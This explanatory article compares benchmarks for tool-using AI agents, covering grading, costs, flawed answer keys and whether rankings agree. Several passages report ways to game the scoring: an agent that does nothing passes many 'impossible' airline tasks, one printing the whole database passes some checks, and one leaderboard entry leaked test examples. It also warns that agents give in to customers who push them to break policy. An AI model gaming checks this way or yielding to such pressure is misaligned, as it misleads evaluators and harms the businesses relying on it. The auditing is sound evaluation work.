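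Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, tests voice agents on phone calls. They completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio, but only 26% to 38% with background noise, interruptions and a poor line. Text agents that could reason before replying reached about 85%.

### BFCL: checking the form of a call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) falls between broad and single-domain benchmarks. Its functions cover many subjects, but most of its original tests only require a model to write the correct function call.

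A program parses the model's call into an *abstract syntax tree*, which breaks it down into the function name and its arguments. It then checks that the name is right, the required parameters are present, and each value has the right type and is on a list of accepted answers. For a weather lookup, the list might accept both "New York" and "New York, NY". This check is fast, repeatable and takes little computing because the function doesn't have to run. But it doesn't test whether the model could use the result, and a model loses credit for a good value that isn't on the list.

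Later versions are closer to agent benchmarks. Version 2 added functions and requests from real users, version 3 added tasks with several turns, and version 4 added web search and memory. In version 3, the program runs the calls on simulated systems, such as a file system, and compares their final state with the correct one, although Wang and colleagues describe this version as still relying on syntax trees. The user's messages are fixed in advance, so, as Cuadron and colleagues point out, they don't capture users whose goals are vague or change along the way.

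### Feature by feature

| | τ-bench and τ²-bench | BFCL | MCP-Bench and MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool discovery | Very little, with about a dozen tools | Choice from a short list | Choice among 6–37 tools (MCP-Atlas) or more than 100 (MCP-Bench) |
| Changes to stored data | Central to most tasks | From version 3 | Not checked directly |
| Rules to obey | A written policy | Those in the request | Those in the request |
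| Talk with the user | Simulated customer | Script | One message |
| Grading | Program | Program | Mostly an LLM judge |
| Repeatability | Fixed data, but the customer varies | High | Live services change |
| Cost per task | About $0.15 with GPT-4.1 | Low | 27–194 seconds (MCP-Atlas), price not given |

The cost of τ²-bench includes $0.06 for the simulated customer, and one run of all 279 tasks came to about $40. The choice of model affects cost far more than the type of benchmark does. On a Princeton leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, the 50 tasks cost $0.31 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $180.49 with Claude Opus 4.1. Opus scored 54%, while o4-mini scored 56% for $11.36. In another harness, o4-mini scored only 18% at the same reasoning setting, so scores on a narrow benchmark can vary with the harness even when the data is fixed.

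τ-bench has explicit rules and long conversations, so it can measure more than an agent's average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it as well suited to measuring how errors build up over a conversation and whether an agent respects limits, such as a refund policy.

Checking stored data also shows which mistakes matter most. Cuadron and colleagues compared agents' calls with those in successful solutions. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing data-changing call was associated with a 96% drop in the odds of success, compared with 19% for a call that only looked something up. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because a wrong change leaves the database in the wrong state. But a mistaken cancellation would also matter more to a real airline than an unnecessary search.

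A safeguard that reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm before each change raised a Qwen3 model's score from 58.5% to 78.2% on a corrected version of the airline tasks. A benchmark made up only of requests for information couldn't have shown this benefit.

Each of these features appears in both broad and single-domain benchmarks. Toolathlon and MCPMark check the final state across several kinds of software. *T1-Bench* (2026) has a simulated customer, policies and fixed data in several service domains, and its tasks can span more than one domain.

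A narrow benchmark can also test tool discovery. In 2026, Sierra added a banking domain to its benchmark, with policies and procedures spread over 698 documents. According to the UK AI Security Institute, which has its own version of the benchmark, the agent has to find many of its tools in those documents and unlock them before it can call them. GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the tasks. Even with the necessary documents supplied, the best result was about 40%, so the models of early 2026 had more trouble acting correctly on the documents than finding them.

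### What can go wrong in a narrow test

Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible. A customer might ask to change a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, noticed that an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Such an agent passes 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent running on GPT-4o scored 35%.

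In another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks, the program only checks whether the agent's reply contains certain database text, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass those too.

The impossible tasks are worth keeping, because refusing forbidden refunds is a large part of the job. The check needs to distinguish a refusal from silence, for example by requiring the agent to look up the ticket and explain the rule to the customer. Until it does, the score for doing nothing should appear next to every other score, since an agent that scores 50% on the airline tasks is only 12 points ahead of one that does nothing.

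τ-bench also had wrong answer keys. In one airline task, the key gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delay although he hadn't changed or cancelled his booking, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors like this limited scores to about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. They also judged the customer's instructions too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. One customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and only one of them counts as correct.

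Auditors disagree about how many tasks are sound. Princeton's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version of the airline tasks that keeps 26 of the 50. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses 25 validated tasks and reports that the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0% on a corrected subset. The average would rise by about that much if agents had almost never solved the other half of the tasks five times in a row.

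Sierra has since corrected all three older domains, using fixes from Amazon, Anthropic and others. New scores are therefore more trustworthy, but they can't be compared with old ones.

Small benchmarks also produce imprecise scores, and leaks in them are easy to miss. With 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error on a score of 50% is about 14 points, and with 26 it is wider. In December 2025, the Princeton team removed one agent's results from *TAU-bench Airline* because its prompt contained examples from the test.

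### Comparison tables in benchmark papers

Papers that introduce a benchmark usually have a table comparing it with earlier ones. Wang and colleagues' table gives MCP-Bench 28 domains, which is the number of its servers. Their text says that the servers cover eleven domains, and then names twelve. The mismatch resembles the one in the table's tool counts, as the numbers for each unit show:

| Unit | ToolBench | MCP-Bench |
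|---|---|---|
| Subject categories | 49 | 11 or 12 |
| Groups of functions | 3,451 | 28 |
| Single functions | 16,464 | 250 |

Wang and colleagues compare ToolBench's 49 domains and 3,451 tools with MCP-Bench's 28 domains and 250 tools. Both MCP-Bench counts come from one level lower in the hierarchy than the ToolBench counts, which makes MCP-Bench look larger relative to ToolBench than it is.

The entry for BFCL in Wang and colleagues' table is also odd. Their introduction groups version 3 with benchmarks that gather large collections of APIs and describes τ-bench as small, but the table lists 24 tools for BFCL and 28 for τ-bench.

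The choice of columns matters as much as the numbers. MCP-Bench is the only benchmark in the table with a tick for all five features, while τ-bench has none. The table has no column for a simulated user or a check of the final state, although Wang and colleagues credit τ-bench with both elsewhere in the paper. In Bandi and colleagues' table, four other benchmarks get the same full set of ticks as MCP-Atlas, but this table also has no column for final-state checks, which MCP-Atlas doesn't have.

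These tables are useful as lists of existing benchmarks. Anyone choosing a benchmark should get the counts from each benchmark's own paper and check what they include.

### Do narrow scores predict broad ones?

There is little evidence on whether scores on single-domain benchmarks predict scores on broad ones. Barres and colleagues mention IntellAgent, which generates test conversations from a company's policies. Its developers found that its scores correlate strongly with τ-bench's, but both test customer service, so the correlation doesn't help predict results on a broad benchmark like MCP-Atlas.

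A rough comparison is possible for three models that Cuadron and colleagues tested on τ-bench and Wang and colleagues tested on MCP-Bench:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected | MCP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% | 0.749 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% | 0.681 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% | 0.678 |

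GPT-5 came last of the three models on the original airline tasks but first on the corrected ones, where the order of all three matched MCP-Bench's. This is very weak evidence that the benchmarks agree, because two rankings of three models match by luck one time in six, and the two teams may have used different versions of Qwen3. The change in ranking is better evidence that faulty tasks can hide any agreement between benchmarks.

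Scores don't carry over well even from one narrow domain to another. GPT-4.1 completed 74% of τ²-bench's retail tasks, 56% of its airline tasks and 34% of its telecoms tasks. On the telecoms tasks, it did worse than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which completed about half.

A proper study would run 20 or more models on both kinds of benchmark, several times each, and compare the rankings. It would also have to measure how consistent each benchmark's rankings are, for example by comparing the ranking from one half of its tasks with the ranking from the other. If the two halves of the airline tasks put different models first, there is no reason to expect another benchmark's ranking to match the airline ranking closely.

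### Which type for which decision

A company that wants an agent to handle refunds should use a narrow test, preferably one built like τ-bench but with the company's own policy, tools and typical customers. It should check pass^k and review every task where the agent wrongly changed a record. Public τ-bench scores are useful only for initial screening. Sierra reports that leading models now regularly score above 80% on the older domains, and Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page marks τ²-bench as saturated, so those tasks no longer separate the best models well.

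Such a company should also test agents with customers who try to talk them into breaking the rules. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* warns that real users will do this, and that an agent can do well on τ-bench and still give in to them.

A broad benchmark is the better guide for a general assistant that connects to dozens of services, because the assistant's developers can't know in advance which tools a request will need. MCP-Atlas suits an assistant that mostly answers questions using a short list of tools. LiveMCPBench is closer to the real job if the assistant has to search a large catalogue of tools, and Toolathlon or MCPMark is closer if it edits files or sends messages.

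A team training a small model to write valid calls can run BFCL's simpler tests after every change and save the expensive benchmarks for versions that pass. Someone choosing between two models a point or two apart on any of these leaderboards would learn more from trying both on 50 of their own tasks, since they could read the failures and decide which ones are acceptable.
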